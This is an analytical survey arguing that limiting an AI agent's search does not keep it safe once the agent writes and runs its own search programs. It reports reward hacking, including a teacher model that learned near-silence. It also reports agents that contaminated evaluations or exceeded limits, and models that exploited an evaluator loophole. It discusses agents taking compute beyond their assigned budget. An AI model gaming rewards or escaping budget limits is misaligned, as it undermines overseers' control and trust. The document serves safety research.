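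Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy can get nearly the highest possible reward this way without diverging much from the predictor. The limit on the required divergence depends mainly on how simple the objective and the new event are, and not on how safely the imitated people behaved. More training data makes simple unprecedented events scarcer, but extremely slowly. The proof assumes an idealized predictor that no computer could run.

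They also tried a practical version, in which a language model played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. The researchers limited its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model to 10 or 20 nats (units based on natural logarithms) over a whole conversation. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say almost nothing. The student fell silent too, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. An automated judge preferred the original model's conversations 88.7% of the time.

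Ten nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the original model would do once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who behaves like this. The agent had stayed close to the model but not to the people the model imitated. It also used no search at runtime, since it had learned the strategy during training.

Agents with tools show related behaviour. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related models on identical multi-step tasks. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had undergone large-scale reinforcement learning, hacked its rewards substantially more often than DeepSeek-V3. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* also cites a 2025 experiment in which training on low-stakes reward hacks led models to find new ones.

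The third premise is therefore reasonable for a policy that imitates ordinary behaviour in ordinary situations, but much weaker for one trained heavily by reward.

### A budget the agent can change

Many systems have a search budget fixed from outside. A 2015 report by Eric Drexler for the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford recommended systems that work on given problems with assigned resources and finish by delivering an answer. *Limited AGI* describes the principle as "don't run the search". If a dangerous search never runs, nobody has to ensure that its answer is safe.

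A code tool can undermine this premise without affecting the others. An agent can greatly enlarge a search by writing one familiar line of code, as in the van example.

The earlier bound gives no protection in this case, because it covered only proposals drawn from the policy, and a program can generate candidates in any way its code specifies. The policy might have a one-in-a-billion chance of proposing the winning strategy directly but a good chance of writing a program that finds it. Commenters on Millidge's post anticipated this in general terms, and one thought it quite likely that people would build search processes around language models, like AutoGPT, an early program that ran a model in a loop.

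*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents that now carry out searches of this kind. Each agent looked for ways to reduce one fault in a small language model, such as deception. It read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and used the benchmark scores to look for a better method. The best of these methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers. This shows that an agent can use tools to find solutions much better than its first proposal. It does not show agents seizing a larger budget, because the experimenters assigned the task and set the conditions.

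Work on limited optimization had already recognized that the limits may fail when an agent can use outside computation. Arbital's *Mild optimization* considers an agent that accepts any good-enough plan, and warns that its optimization may not stay mild if it can build something outside itself more complicated than a pocket calculator. MIRI made a related point that a quantilizer will avoid handing its decisions to a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under its baseline distribution. But starting an optimizer is not bizarre for an agent trained on programming.

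For an agent with tools, the fixed budget is therefore the first premise to fail. It can fail suddenly, when a scaffold gives an unchanged policy a code tool, while the other premises weaken gradually as training by reward increases or situations become less familiar.

Only a claim about the agent's habits remains, perhaps that it seldom starts large searches, or starts them only for narrow problems with sensible measures. That may well be true of a particular agent, but someone has to check, and the original argument was supposed to make checking unnecessary.

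An agent that writes search programs can also give each program any measure it knows how to code. The route network could not switch to minimizing tolls without retraining, a loss of flexibility that Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* describes as a drawback of amortization. The agent largely avoids this drawback, so the words "whatever its objective" are no longer justified.

### Bounded ability and bounded aims

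An agent has *bounded ability* if the strategies it can find and carry out are limited, and *bounded aims* if what it tries to bring about is limited. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, similarly separates controlling an AI system's motivations from controlling its options. The argument from limited search supports only the conclusion that an agent's ability is bounded, but people can easily mistake the resulting modest behaviour for evidence of bounded aims.

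Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible within a limited space, time and amount of effort. Its example is the enchanted broomstick from *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, which has to fill a cauldron by one o'clock. Suppose the broomstick accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of leaving the cauldron at least 90% full. At first it has one bucket and a fixed routine for carrying water. Then someone gives it a pump, a fast computer and a planning program. Its ability is no longer limited as it was, since it could now work out how to flood the workshop, but its aim is still bounded. A few buckets of water still meet the requirement, and no larger plan counts as better.

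A second broomstick tries to maximize the probability that the cauldron is full. Its camera might be faulty, so it can never be certain, and there is always a slight gain from adding more water or checking again. With one bucket, it fills the cauldron just as the first broomstick does and then makes a small mess. With the pump and the planner, it has a reason to use everything it can reach. An observer who saw only their first few trips with a bucket could not tell the two broomsticks apart.

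Bounded aims are not a complete safeguard either. The first broomstick's rule allows it to stop early but does not forbid flooding the workshop, since that also meets the 95% requirement. This is one reason an agent with a limited goal might still start a stronger optimizer.

Developers also have to instil bounded aims that carry over to new situations. An agent that learned to be content with a few buckets, for example, may not be content with a few processors. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to shape a model's general tendencies by training it on documents about aligned or misaligned behaviour, after its initial training and before its training in reasoning. The effects tended to disappear after the reasoning training and did not carry over to more realistic tests of the model in conversations and as an agent. So limiting an agent's aims instead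 of its search does not avoid the problem of generalization.

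## Scaffolds and longer reasoning: who decides how much search is done

The argument from limited search only works if someone other than the agent sets the search budget. For a language model, this may be the scaffold's designer, who writes a number into a program, or the user, who picks an effort setting. But the model may also decide when to stop, and if it has tools, it may use resources that nobody assigned to the task. Even the simplest ways to give a language model more search differ in who controls the amount.

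### Sampling complete answers

Best-of-N sampling works for language models much as it does for the van's routes. A program sends the model the same question N times and keeps the answer with the best score. The answers differ because the model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible tokens. The designer sets N, and the model's output can't change it.

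Scoring answers is harder than scoring routes, because most questions have no measure as simple as length. If the answer is code, the program can run tests on it. If the answer is a number, the program can return the most common one, which is called majority voting. Otherwise the program usually needs a second model that predicts which answers are good, and selecting strongly on those predictions can lead to reward hacking.

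To separate a model's ability to produce a good answer from a program's ability to recognize one, researchers use *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a hundred attempts. Pass@k assumes perfect scoring, so it is an upper limit on what best-of-N can achieve with the same samples.

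Agents bring another difficulty because their attempts can have lasting effects. If an agent sends an email in each of ten attempts, all ten emails stay sent even if nine attempts are discarded. A scaffold can avoid this by sampling several possible next actions at each turn and carrying out only the best. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) mentions a version for web browsing that varies the number of samples with the model's uncertainty about the action. The designer sets that rule, but the model's outputs affect how much search is done.

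### Searching over partial answers

Tree search scores unfinished answers, which avoids wasting computation on completing one that has already gone wrong. According to *Are More Tokens Rational?* (2026), Tree of Thoughts, a well-known scaffold from 2023, treats answering as an explicit search that can look ahead and backtrack.

In a typical version, the program asks the model for several possible next steps and rates each partial answer. It continues from the highest-rated ones and goes back to an earlier step if those fail. The ratings may come from the same model or from a *process reward model*, which developers train to grade intermediate steps. The program stops when it finds an acceptable answer or uses up the steps or model calls the designer allowed.

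Suppose the model proposes five options at each of four steps, giving 5⁴ = 625 possible complete answers. A program that keeps only the two best partial answers at each step makes 5 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 35 ratings. The result depends on how accurate those ratings are, because discarding one option at the first step rules out 125 complete answers. AlphaGo Zero's tree search could rely on the exact rules of Go and a clear winner at the end of each game, but a scaffold for answering questions often has no equivalent of either.

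### Chains of reasoning learned in training

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 can try another approach without an outer program prompting them to. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, usually with verifiable rewards.

For each training problem, the model writes several complete attempts, often 8 or 16, and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. This outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so the reasoning can take any form that leads to correct answers. Trying a second method, checking a sum and abandoning a failed approach all tend to help, so training strengthens them.

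At runtime, the policy generates both the candidates and the text that evaluates them. It stops when it produces a marker that ends the reasoning or reaches a token limit. The marker is a token like any other, so the training that shapes the reasoning also shapes when the policy produces the marker.

A reasoning model is hard to classify as either an amortized policy or explicit search. Suppose it writes down one route for a van and its length, then another that is 3 km shorter, and answers with the second. An amortized policy produced each token without first comparing alternative routes. Yet over the whole text, the model generated options and compared them by a measure of success, which is explicit search.

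The two descriptions apply at different levels. Training has amortized a way of searching, and the model uses it at runtime to compare today's routes. If the owner asks for the lowest tolls instead, the model can write out the tolls and compare those without retraining. In this way, it resembles a search program more than the route network. But it learned in training how many routes to try, whether to check its arithmetic and when to settle for an answer.

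The written comparison may also have little influence on the answer. A model could settle on a route early and then write a comparison that supports it, much as the chess network's last layer could override the look-ahead in earlier layers. Counting the candidates in a chain of reasoning therefore gives only a rough estimate of how much the model searched.

### New solutions or more probable ones

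Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new solutions or makes it more likely to produce ones it already had. The current dispute largely began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

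Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics questions that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's answers. They concluded that the training makes known solutions more likely and adds no fundamentally new ones.

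If so, reinforcement learning moves search from runtime into training. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 64 attempts, and the trained model solves it on the first attempt. Training has then put about six bits of selection into the policy. Without that training, the same selection would have taken dozens of samples at runtime and a reliable way to check them.

Language-model agents show a similar pattern. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, compared 14 base models with their fully trained versions on three sets of tasks involving tools. One set was WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model attempted each task 128 times:

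| Result over 128 attempts | Base model | Fully trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeded | 0.0% of tasks | 26.0% |
| Sometimes succeeded | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never succeeded | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Repeated sampling helps only with tasks in the middle row. Across all the models and tasks, training reduced the benefit of retries in 36 of 42 cases. The base models ran in a scaffold that suited them, and the trained models ran with extended reasoning turned off, so the result may not hold for agents that reason at length.

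Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that a falling pass@k can hide real gains. If a model solves a problem in one of eight training attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 is already almost 1. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can narrow the range of answers. In their experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it made a larger number unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks.

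However, a solution missing from 256 attempts may still have had a probability of one in 10,000, so a solution is "new" only relative to a sampling budget. The clearest case for new solutions comes from a larger jump in *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots. A 4-billion-parameter model solved none of one family of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward failed because no attempt earned any reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, before switching back to the all-or-nothing reward. Complete solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 more training steps, then rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved the whole test set.

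Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) help explain the difference in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. With an all-or-nothing reward, a model that already produced the quotation about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably, but one that started at about 0.5% did not. When models were instead rewarded for getting closer to the quotation, even those that almost never produced it could learn it.

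The two sides' findings are therefore compatible. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) proposes judging the effect of training relative to what the base model can already do. An all-or-nothing reward can strengthen only what the model happens to sample, so it often sharpens existing behaviour. It can still build new strategies from successes on easier problems, as the shortcuts observed by Abdulsalam and colleagues show. Partial credit can lead a policy through small improvements to solutions it would hardly ever have sampled. Whether a trained policy can be expected to stay near its earlier behaviour thus depends on how developers rewarded it. Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the leading ones.

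### Where extra compute stops helping

More runtime compute usually improves results up to a point, but that point varies widely. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models between 500 and 16,000 tokens for each of 60 competition mathematics problems. The models solved 28.2% and 24.8% of the problems at 500 tokens, and accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens before falling.

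Agents can use far larger budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models at the UK AI Security Institute, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models could submit answers repeatedly, and a run counted as a success if any answer was correct. The table shows averages across the models. Its last two columns compare one long run with ten shorter runs that together have the same budget, with any correct answer again counting as a success.

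| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain in points | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
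| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The lower figure in each budget range is typical of published tests. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. On that benchmark, the two oldest models stopped improving earlier than most of the newer ones. In a separate set of cybersecurity challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

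Feedback also made a large difference on some tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the scaffold gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 points when it did not. Even the lower figure overstates how well the models did, because the scoring gave credit for a correct answer that the model later replaced with a wrong one.

In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) tested four coding agents, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, using up to 100 million tokens per run. The agents worked on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up a program, each with a numerical score but no known best answer. To compare progress across problems, the researchers used Elo ratings, treating an agent's best result at each budget as a player.

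This gives a precise standard for comparison. Suppose one program keeps the best of n independent attempts and another the best of m. If there are no ties, each of the n + m attempts is equally likely to be the best overall, so the odds that it belongs to the first program are n to m. An Elo lead of D corresponds to odds of 10^(D/400) to 1. Therefore

D = 400 log₁₀(n/m)

Independent sampling gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, whatever the task. Doubling the budget doubles the number of random draws, which adds one bit of optimization and about 120 points.

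Several agents at first improved faster than this, presumably because they learned from earlier attempts in the same run. Their gains then slowed, and by the largest budgets all four were gaining less than independent sampling would. For the agent Kimi Code on a packing problem, the change came at 38 million tokens. With a total budget of 100 million, three separate runs beat one long run by 264 Elo points and ten short runs by 355. (The researchers' rule for choosing the number of runs rounds down, so it should have predicted two rather than the three they report.)

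Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent commits early to one approach, which then becomes increasingly hard to leave. Top human contestants in programming contests lasting 10 to 14 days showed the opposite pattern, gaining more from each later doubling of time. The comparison somewhat favours people because the researchers selected contestants who had finished near the top.

These token counts are not all comparable. The 12,000 tokens at which accuracy peaked in mathematics were the length of a single chain of reasoning, while the agents' counts of millions of tokens include text that the model rereads at every turn. In one of Kimi Code's runs, only about 3 million of the 100 million tokens were new.

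### Four ways to set the budget

The cases so far differ in who can make the search larger:

| Who sets the budget | How | Example | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Writes a limit into the scaffold | N in best-of-N sampling | The number itself |
| User | Chooses a setting for a request | Low or high effort | The designer's limits |
| Model | Continues, stops or makes another call | Ending a chain of reasoning | The designer's and user's limits |
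| Model, using resources from outside the run | Adds compute that the scaffold did not assign to the task | Starting a job on another machine | Whatever those resources allow |

Several of these limits usually apply at once, and the tightest one determines how much search takes place. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the designers capped total tokens and limited each model call to 16,000 reasoning tokens. They also ended a run if the model gave equivalent answers three times in a row. When models received no feedback on SWE-Bench Pro, 92% of runs ended through repetition and 8% used up their tokens. On TerminalBench, 34% used up their tokens. A larger total cap would have made no difference to most of these runs, because the models had run out of new answers first.

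In the experiment with 100 million tokens, by contrast, when an agent stopped early, the researchers resumed its run. The results show what agents do with a very large budget, but not whether they would choose to use one.

Effort settings divide control over reasoning between user and model. *Steering thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers using Claude, lists five levels (low, medium, high, xhigh and max) that affect how readily and how deeply Claude reasons before answering. According to Anthropic, lower effort reduces the time spent exploring options and checking work but leaves the model's core abilities intact. A level does not correspond to a fixed number of tokens. At every level, Claude decides for each request whether to reason at all, and at max the length of its reasoning is unconstrained.

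Some scaffolds let the model decide even more. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) removes the fixed loop that normally controls when the model is called again and what text it is given. The model instead writes a program that controls both, and the scaffold only runs it. The model can therefore set up its own version of best-of-N. When O'Connor asked GPT-5.4 to run an auction by calling itself for three bids and picking the highest, it succeeded in all eight trials.

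On ordinary coding tasks, however, GPT-5.4 seldom used this freedom to search more widely. It mostly combined tool calls and discarded text it no longer needed, and it used about a quarter as many tokens as in a standard scaffold. This shows that a model with control over its budget does not necessarily use more tokens, but it is only weak evidence about what a model would do unprompted, because the instructions had encouraged GPT-5.4 to save space in this way.

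Developers may also have given little direct attention to when agents should stop. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, reviewed 84 works up to May 2026 and found no explicit reinforcement learning method for training teams of agents to decide when to stop. A team may still learn this as a side effect of training on results, but an ordinary outcome reward includes no penalty for unnecessary work unless the developer adds one.

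Using resources from outside the run is a separate category because the designer's and user's limits no longer cap the total amount of search. An agent that writes a route-search program and runs it on the processor it was given still sets its search budget within the run. If it rents a server to run the same program, it is using outside resources. A token limit may not distinguish these cases, since a program can search for a day without the model producing another token.

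## Agents that write and run their own search programs

An agent that can run code can compare far more options than it could write out. Suppose the van now has 12 addresses and again starts and ends at the same one. There are 11!/2, or 19,958,400, possible round trips. Writing down one route and its length might take 40 tokens, so comparing all the routes in text would take about 800 million tokens. The agent can make the same comparison with a program of only a few dozen lines.

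To write the search program, the agent has to choose an objective, constraints and a search method. Here the objective is the total distance, and the constraints are that the van visits every address once and returns to the start. The simplest method tries every order and keeps the shortest. This requires adding about 240 million distances, which takes a fast program around a second.

Dynamic programming gets the same answer with much less work. For each set of addresses the van could have visited, and each address in that set where it could be now, the program stores only the shortest route. A longer route through the same addresses to the same endpoint cannot be part of the best full route. This method takes about 56,000 additions for 12 addresses and about 1.1 billion for the 24 in the earlier example, which is still manageable. A program that checked a billion complete routes per second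 would need about 400,000 years for those 24. So the agent may gain much more from recalling a good textbook method than from a larger search budget.

Suppose the program returns a route of 38 kilometres. The agent checks the map and sees that two consecutive stops are on opposite banks of a river. The program placed them together because the agent had given it straight-line distances. The agent substitutes road distances, runs the program again and gets a different route of 47 kilometres. The original program had correctly optimized the wrong objective. This cycle of writing, running, reading the score and revising is itself a search over programs.

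### Loops with fixed search rules

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for better programs by following rules that its designers fixed. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores each new program. AlphaEvolve repeatedly picks some of the better programs so far, has a language model modify them, scores the results and keeps the best. One of its selection rules, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program in each of several categories so that one early success does not displace every other approach.

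Other systems use different selection rules. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) describes one that arranges programs in a tree and chooses among them much as AlphaGo Zero chose which moves to explore. In all these designs, the model sees only the earlier programs that the selection rule picks.

A model call is slow and expensive compared with checking a typical candidate solution, so a loop of model calls could easily try fewer options than a conventional search. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, got around this by having AlphaEvolve write programs that search. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it could, and was scored on that object. One model call could therefore start a search through millions of candidates.

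Each new program started from the best object found so far. Programs that searched broadly tended to do well early in a run, and those that made small refinements did well later. Across 67 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and beat it in several. On one fairly easy problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one but still beat the published result for a few dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate constructions.

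The model wrote the search methods in these experiments but did not control the compute budget. Georgiev and colleagues note that total processor time is proportional to the number of model calls, because each evaluation has a fixed time limit.

### Agents that control the search

Fixing the search rules in advance assumes that the designer knows better than the model how to search. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite a comparison of 30 fixed strategies in which none was reliably better than a simple baseline. Their system gives a coding agent a database of every earlier attempt. The agent can select programs by the MAP-Elites rule or a tree-search rule, each of which takes one database query, or make up its own rule. It also decides when to end a session and let a new agent continue with a fresh context. The system's programs would have placed first in seven past contests on AtCoder, a competitive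 programming site.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly removed the external controller in *The Optimizer Is the Agent*. Their system, ReASearch, searches for the prompt, program or training script with the highest expected reward. Evaluation is one of the agent's tools, and the agent decides when to use it, what to change next and when to go back to an earlier version. The table compares ReASearch with systems whose designers set the search rules, although one of them, AdaEvolve, adjusts some of its rules during a run. Higher scores are better.

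| Task | System with designed rules | ReASearch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for competition mathematics | 50.7% (GEPA) | 52.0% |
| Prompts for command-line tasks | 42.2% (GEPA) | 53.3% |
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 12.5% (AdaEvolve) | 50.0% |
| Spreading out 12 points (area of smallest triangle) | 0.0255 (AdaEvolve) | 0.0326 |
| Scheduling database transactions | 4,329 (ShinkaEvolve) | 4,237 |

The systems in the last row used GPT-5, and the rest used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Switching to GPT-5 shrank the lead on the visual puzzles to 6.7 percentage points and left the two systems almost tied on the task of spreading out 12 points.

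Some of the best results came from reducing the space to search. In the problem with 12 points, the agent noticed that its best arrangement was symmetrical. It added this symmetry to the program as a constraint, which reduced 24 unknown coordinates to two free parameters. The resulting program matched the best known solution. In a problem about packing circles into a square, the agent worked out that once the centres are fixed, a standard method finds the best radii in about 4 milliseconds, so it only had to search over the centres' positions.

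Part of the controller remains, however. On every turn, the scaffold shows the agent its best result, its last 20 experiments and the lessons it has recorded, and adds warnings after several evaluations without improvement. ReASearch beat Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on four of five machine-learning tasks. Li and colleagues attribute the lead to these reminders, because the two agents had equivalent instructions. Those instructions also set out the basic cycle, telling both agents to try a change, keep it if it helped, and continue without stopping.

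Li and colleagues compared systems by calls to the official evaluator, with a limit of 500 for each circle-packing problem. The total search budget is also unclear, because this limit did not cover any searching the agent did by running its own Python code. Each run could last up to 300 seconds by default, and the agent ran its own code in more than 70% of its tool calls when optimizing prompts and programs.

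Self-programmed execution, in which the model writes its own control loop, goes further. O'Connor proves that such a model can in principle implement any computable way of running an agent, so it could write itself a loop like AlphaEvolve's. GPT-5.4 could write its own control loops for simple games. It ran twenty questions correctly in seven of eight trials, using separate calls to itself to ask the questions. It succeeded in only four of eight trials when it had to pass a sentence through a chain of calls that each rephrased it.

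### Stored knowledge or search

When an agent improves code, it may be searching effectively or mostly recalling what good code looks like. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by giving language models problems where stored knowledge should help less. In one set of experiments, models had 50 guesses to find the lowest point of an unknown function. They saw only the range of allowed inputs and the results of their earlier guesses.

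Redko and colleagues compared the models' guesses with three other methods. CMA-ES, a conventional algorithm, samples points from a bell-shaped distribution, then moves and reshapes it toward the points that score well. Centaur lets a language model override some of CMA-ES's choices. The third method puts the model inside a tree search. The table shows how many problems each side won, averaged over three models.

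| Problems | Model vs CMA-ES | Model vs Centaur | Model vs tree search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented functions | 82–18 | 81–19 | 87–13 |
| 100 based on physical systems | 40–60 | 33–67 | 54–46 |
| 48 standard tests, two variables | 26–22 | 23–25 | 29–19 |
| 48 standard tests, five variables | 13–35 | 10–38 | 25–23 |

The models searched greedily, staying near the best point they had found. This worked on the invented functions, which have many low points, but often failed on the physical problems, where the best point is isolated. On the physical problems, the models explored about 22% of the space on average, while CMA-ES explored 71%. When the researchers supplied ten random points and asked for five more, each model's next guess was always close to the best of the ten. Asking the models to act as Bayesian optimizers, which explore uncertain regions, did not change this.

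The researchers then tested the models on kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors. The models wrote them in either CUDA, a common language, or TVM IR, which is much rarer in public code, with feedback over up to five attempts. For gpt-oss-120b on the harder kernels with small inputs, the share of correct kernels rose from 33% to 44% in CUDA but fell from 65% to 35% in TVM IR. MetaSchedule, a conventional search program, did about as well as the models on TVM IR kernels at the benchmark's usual input sizes. For unusually small inputs, it produced the faster kernel 65–71% of the time, depending on the model.

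The models also tended to reuse the same few settings regardless of input size, which made some kernels up to 1.76 times slower than they could have been. These results fit the view that the models depend heavily on stored knowledge, but do not show how much of the models' success comes from it. Familiarity was also not the only difference between the languages, because the TVM IR tasks, unlike the CUDA tasks, began with a working program.

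The models in the function experiments had to choose every point themselves, but an agent with a code tool could run CMA-ES, which is available in standard software libraries. The agent's greedy habits would then matter less, as long as it recognized when to use the library.

The same caution applies to *OPT-BENCH* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models on 20 machine-learning tasks and 10 hard combinatorial problems, including the travelling salesman problem. Each model had up to 20 attempts. In one condition it could see its earlier attempts and their results, and in the other it started afresh each time. GPT-4o did better when it could see its earlier attempts on 18 of the 20 machine-learning tasks, but on only 4 of the 10 combinatorial problems.

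GPT-4o did better with the history on 18 machine-learning tasks, which was unusually high; nine other large models did so on 11 to 15. In the combinatorial half, the models also had to write out answers directly, without using code to find them. They often discarded an invalid tour entirely instead of repairing the broken link. These results are good evidence that searching in text is difficult, at least for these older models, but little evidence about an agent that can write the 12-address program.

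In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) let agents write code and gave them the task of improving other agents. The optimizing agent could edit the other agent's prompts, tools and program, and could evaluate its changes eight times. The objective was the highest expected score on unseen tasks within that limit, which a gatekeeping program enforced. The researchers had found that agents without such controls could contaminate the evaluation or exceed the limit.

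With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the optimizer, the best configuration raised the average score over five benchmarks from 0.50 to 0.61. Standard Claude Code reached 0.53, and GEPA, which changed only prompts, tool descriptions and parameters, reached 0.54. Most of the gain came from tasks that involved using tools. On two sets of reasoning questions, agents scored about the same on unseen questions with 2 evaluations as with 32.

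The agents could change almost anything in the code, but after their first evaluation they tried changing the prompt more than half the time. Their changes also became less varied as they went on. Ursekar and colleagues suggest that agents return to editing prompts when more ambitious changes fail. A larger search budget is less useful if the policy keeps proposing similar changes.

Experiments with recent models have had more mixed results. In *Omokage*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 28 models convert 30 programs into fast graphics-processor code, with no limit on how much they could do. The researchers compared the results with an estimate of how fast the original algorithm could run on the hardware. The four large Claude models often wrote small search programs, such as a loop that times the code with each possible block size. This kind of search made up 36–43% of their shell commands.

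Google's Gemini 4 Neon rarely ran its own parameter searches, yet its working solutions had the highest average speed, at 2.0 times the estimated limit, compared with 1.6 for Claude Opus 5.5. Part of its lead came from replacing the original algorithm with a mathematically different one, which can beat a limit calculated for the original. On the 24 programs where no model replaced the algorithm, Opus 5.5 led by 1.6 to 1.4. Parameter searches can be useful, but they cannot find a better algorithm outside the options they try.

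### What running a program adds

A model can only estimate which of two programs will do better if it doesn't run them. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate these estimates are in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* They collected machine-learning programs written by agents and asked models to pick the better program in each of 18,438 pairs, using a description of the task and a report on the data. DeepSeek-V3.2 chose correctly 61.5% of the time when it could reason first, compared with 50% for guessing. When it had to rank more than two programs, it put the best one first only 31.1% of the time.

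Running a program replaces such a guess with a measurement, but in machine learning a single run can take hours. To save time, Zheng and colleagues built an agent that predicted which candidates were promising and ran only those. It reached good solutions six times as fast as an agent without this screening, and its final results were 6% better.

Measuring a van route takes little compute, and a program can add up the lengths of millions of routes without making an arithmetic mistake. But the program measures only what its code defines, as the river example showed.

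### What the policy still decides

Choosing the right objective is often difficult even for people. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, notes that many details of an experiment emerge only after it starts. According to *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), changing the part of the code that AlphaEvolve can edit changes the search strategy, but changing the evaluator changes what the experiment means. If the scores do not guide the search smoothly, it tends to stall or exploit loopholes.

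*Omokage* describes a loophole in a task to find the shortest distances between all points in a network. The researchers had assigned the length of each link at random from 0 to 256, and so many links had length zero that every shortest distance was zero. Four models exploited this with code that ran 24 to 78 times faster than the estimated limit. The code gave correct answers for those inputs but did not solve the general problem. The shortcut stopped working after the researchers switched to real measurements of internet delays.

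In AlphaEvolve, a person writes the evaluator, and in ReASearch, the researchers provided it. An agent that writes its own search program for a user often has to write the evaluator too. If the user asks for "a good route", the agent's policy has to determine whether to measure that in kilometres, minutes or fuel, and whether late deliveries are forbidden or only penalized. The policy also defines the search space. If the program allows for only one van, the search can't find a cheaper plan that uses two.

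The agent must also decide when to stop. In the *Omokage* experiments, a separate language model reviewed the records of 840 sessions and judged only six decisions to stop justified, five of which Opus 5.5 had made. The large Claude models mostly carried on without further gains, while the best Gemini models and OpenAI's models mostly stopped without giving a reason. The exact count may be unreliable because a model made the judgments, but the two groups used an unlimited budget very differently.

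For the 12-address route, deciding when to stop is easy because the program can prove that it has found the best answer. Most of the problems in these studies have no such proof, so the policy or the scaffold's limits determine whether the program runs for another hour or on another machine.

### An objective written into the code

One line of the route program computes f by adding up distances, and another computes the argmin by keeping the route with the smallest total. Anyone can read and edit both lines. A fully amortized route network uses neither f nor the argmin at runtime. The program fits the strict definition of an optimizer that Demski quoted, because it searches for options that score well on an explicitly represented objective.

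The model that wrote the program need not fit that definition. Code that minimizes a total distance is common in textbooks and public software, and a model can produce it as the likely continuation of a request for a delivery route, just as it produces the line that loads a mathematics library. The model does not have to represent short routes as a goal. The program searches just as thoroughly either way, so the search does not reveal what the agent itself is aiming for, if anything.

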